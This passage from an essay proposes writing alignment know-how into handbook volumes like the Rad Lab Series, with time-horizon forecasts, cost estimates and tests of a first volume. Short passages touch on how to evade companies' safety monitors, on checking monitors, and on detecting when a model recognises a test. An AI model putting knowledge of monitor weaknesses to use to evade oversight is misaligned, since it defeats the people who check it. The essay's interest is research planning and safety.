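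Working practice may change more slowly than these figures suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from such tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

It can also be hard to tell what is out of date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the best estimate was already about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. It had changed its tasks by then, so the numbers are not strictly comparable,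 but the January forecast no longer looks far wrong.

A text that ages quickly can still be worth writing. Suppose r people read it each month, it saves each of the first readers an amount s, and its usefulness halves every h months. If it comes out d months after its authors finish the contents, the total saving is

r × s × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−d/h).

If the text's value halves every six months and it is published without delay, its total value equals that of 8.7 months of reading at full value. A six-month delay halves that total. A two-year delay, roughly the wait for a typical volume of the Series after its authors' pay had stopped, leaves 6 per cent of the original total. The half-life is a guess, and it would be much longer for advice on judging an experiment than for advice on one model's behaviour. On these assumptions, authors should publish each chapter as soon as it is ready and favour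 methods over facts about current models.

**Unsettled theory.** Lifland's group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Alignment cannot yet have a counterpart to the *Waveguide Handbook*, whose numbers came from settled theory. But some know-how can be written down before the theory is settled. Feldmeier wrote a useful chapter on making magnetrons with hardly any theory, and most of the Navy's studies needed only simple statistics. Where experts disagree, an editor could print two experts' judgements of the same experiment, with their reasons, rather than hide the disagreement, as Bissell's textbooks hid recent disputes from students.

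Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques once somebody has published them. If that works, papers and online posts may already be enough. They come out faster than books, and readers can ask questions in the comments. But in 1945 the Navy's analysts already had nearly 300 studies and memoranda, and Morse and Kimball still thought it worth rewriting them for outsiders. Arb Research's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so a newcomer can use their work to find posts but not to decide which of two conflicting posts to trust. An editor could start from the posts and use the comments to find out where readers got stuck.

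Anthropic's redactions show that it takes seriously the danger of helping competitors. An account of how to evade a company's monitors could also help attackers, or a model that read it. OSRD handled similar problems by sending summary reports to authorised readers and publishing monographs for everyone else. Alignment laboratories could do the same.

The pace of change makes commercial secrets easier to release. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, most methods will have lost their competitive value after a year, and a company could agree to release them then. It would be hard to argue that a year-old method is both useless to readers and too valuable to show rivals. Weaknesses in monitors are an exception, because a company may not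 have fixed them within a year.

**AI as author and reader.** Models could already do much of the work of Newton's 75 typists and 100 draftsmen, and could have written Henney's many thousands of index entries. Judgement is harder to delegate, which weakens the argument that people need not bother with records because AI systems will soon both write and read them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

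Later models may do better at both. Even then, people would need an independent way to judge a model's record of how to check models. A model also cannot summarise a reason that no researcher put into a log or a message. To get that reason, a person or a model has to interview the researcher.

### A plan for one volume

A first volume could cover only how to tell whether a result about a model's behaviour is real. It would explain how to build a test task and confirm that it can be solved, how much results vary between identical runs, how to find out whether a model has recognised a test, and how to check a monitor. It would include failed tests and the full records of several cases, so that readers could practise separating relevant details from irrelevant ones. It would leave out how to make models more capable, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

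The Rad Lab had about nine authors and editors for each volume. A team of nine today could include an editor with the final say, six researchers on leave from at least two companies, and an engineer to run every example. The ninth member should be good at machine learning but new to alignment, and should try each procedure and report where the instructions fail.

In the first month, the editor and the companies would agree on the outline and mark each entry for immediate release, release after a year, or omission. The volume would list any omitted headings that revealed nothing confidential. The authors would then write full time for six months, putting chapters online as they finished them. Testing and revision would take two more months.

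Buderi's total for the Series comes to about $18,300 a volume. The cost today depends heavily on how one scales it:

| Basis | Cost of one volume |
|---|---|
| Consumer prices, roughly 17 times their 1946 level | about $310,000 |
| American output per person, nearly 60 times its 1946 level | just over $1 million |
| Nine people for six months at $1 million a year each | $4.5 million |

The first two figures have the same gaps as Buderi's total. The third is the safest for planning because the writers would come from companies that pay very well, though $1 million a year is only an assumption. The tests described below would add about $600,000 in pay, bringing the total to $5.1 million before computing costs. If the volume saved each reader two weeks of work at the same rate of pay, the savings from about 130 early readers would cover that total. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent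 of more than 500 full-time workers are improving models' behaviour through training, so 130 readers is plausible.

A foundation or a government institute could pay, provided the editor, rather than the companies, decided what to include within the agreed outline.

To test the volume, an outside team would have to reproduce a result from the text alone. Anthropic's experiment on where to place a reminder of Mythos 5's limits is a good pattern. The volume's authors would run a similar experiment on a publicly downloadable model, with 100 runs for each position of the reminder, and keep the results sealed. The outside team would build its own version from the text. If the true rates at which the model stopped were near the 90 and 40 per cent that Anthropic found, the differences the two teams measured between positions would usually vary by no more than 16 percentage points through chance alone.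 A larger gap would suggest that the text had left something out.

A good team might succeed without the book, so the test needs a comparison. Eight pairs of researchers could be given two weeks each, with four pairs chosen at random to work from the book and the other four from existing papers and posts. If all four pairs with the book succeeded and all four without it failed, the probability of that split by luck would be 1 in 70. Three successes against one would be too weak to show that the book helped, since luck would produce a result at least that favourable about a quarter of the time.

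Reproducing an experiment does not require much taste, so a test modelled on Lawson's betting curves could be added. It would use 40 pairs of small models. In half the pairs, the two models would differ only by chance, and in the other half, one would have had training that changed its behaviour. Readers would see the test results for each pair and say whether the difference was real. If W is the fraction a reader got right, 2W − 1 is the reader's score corrected for lucky guesses. Someone guessing would get 30 or more of the 40 right about once in a thousand attempts.

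The authors should keep every question the readers wanted to ask and answer the common ones in the next edition. They would need new readers to test that edition, because the first group would already know the answers.
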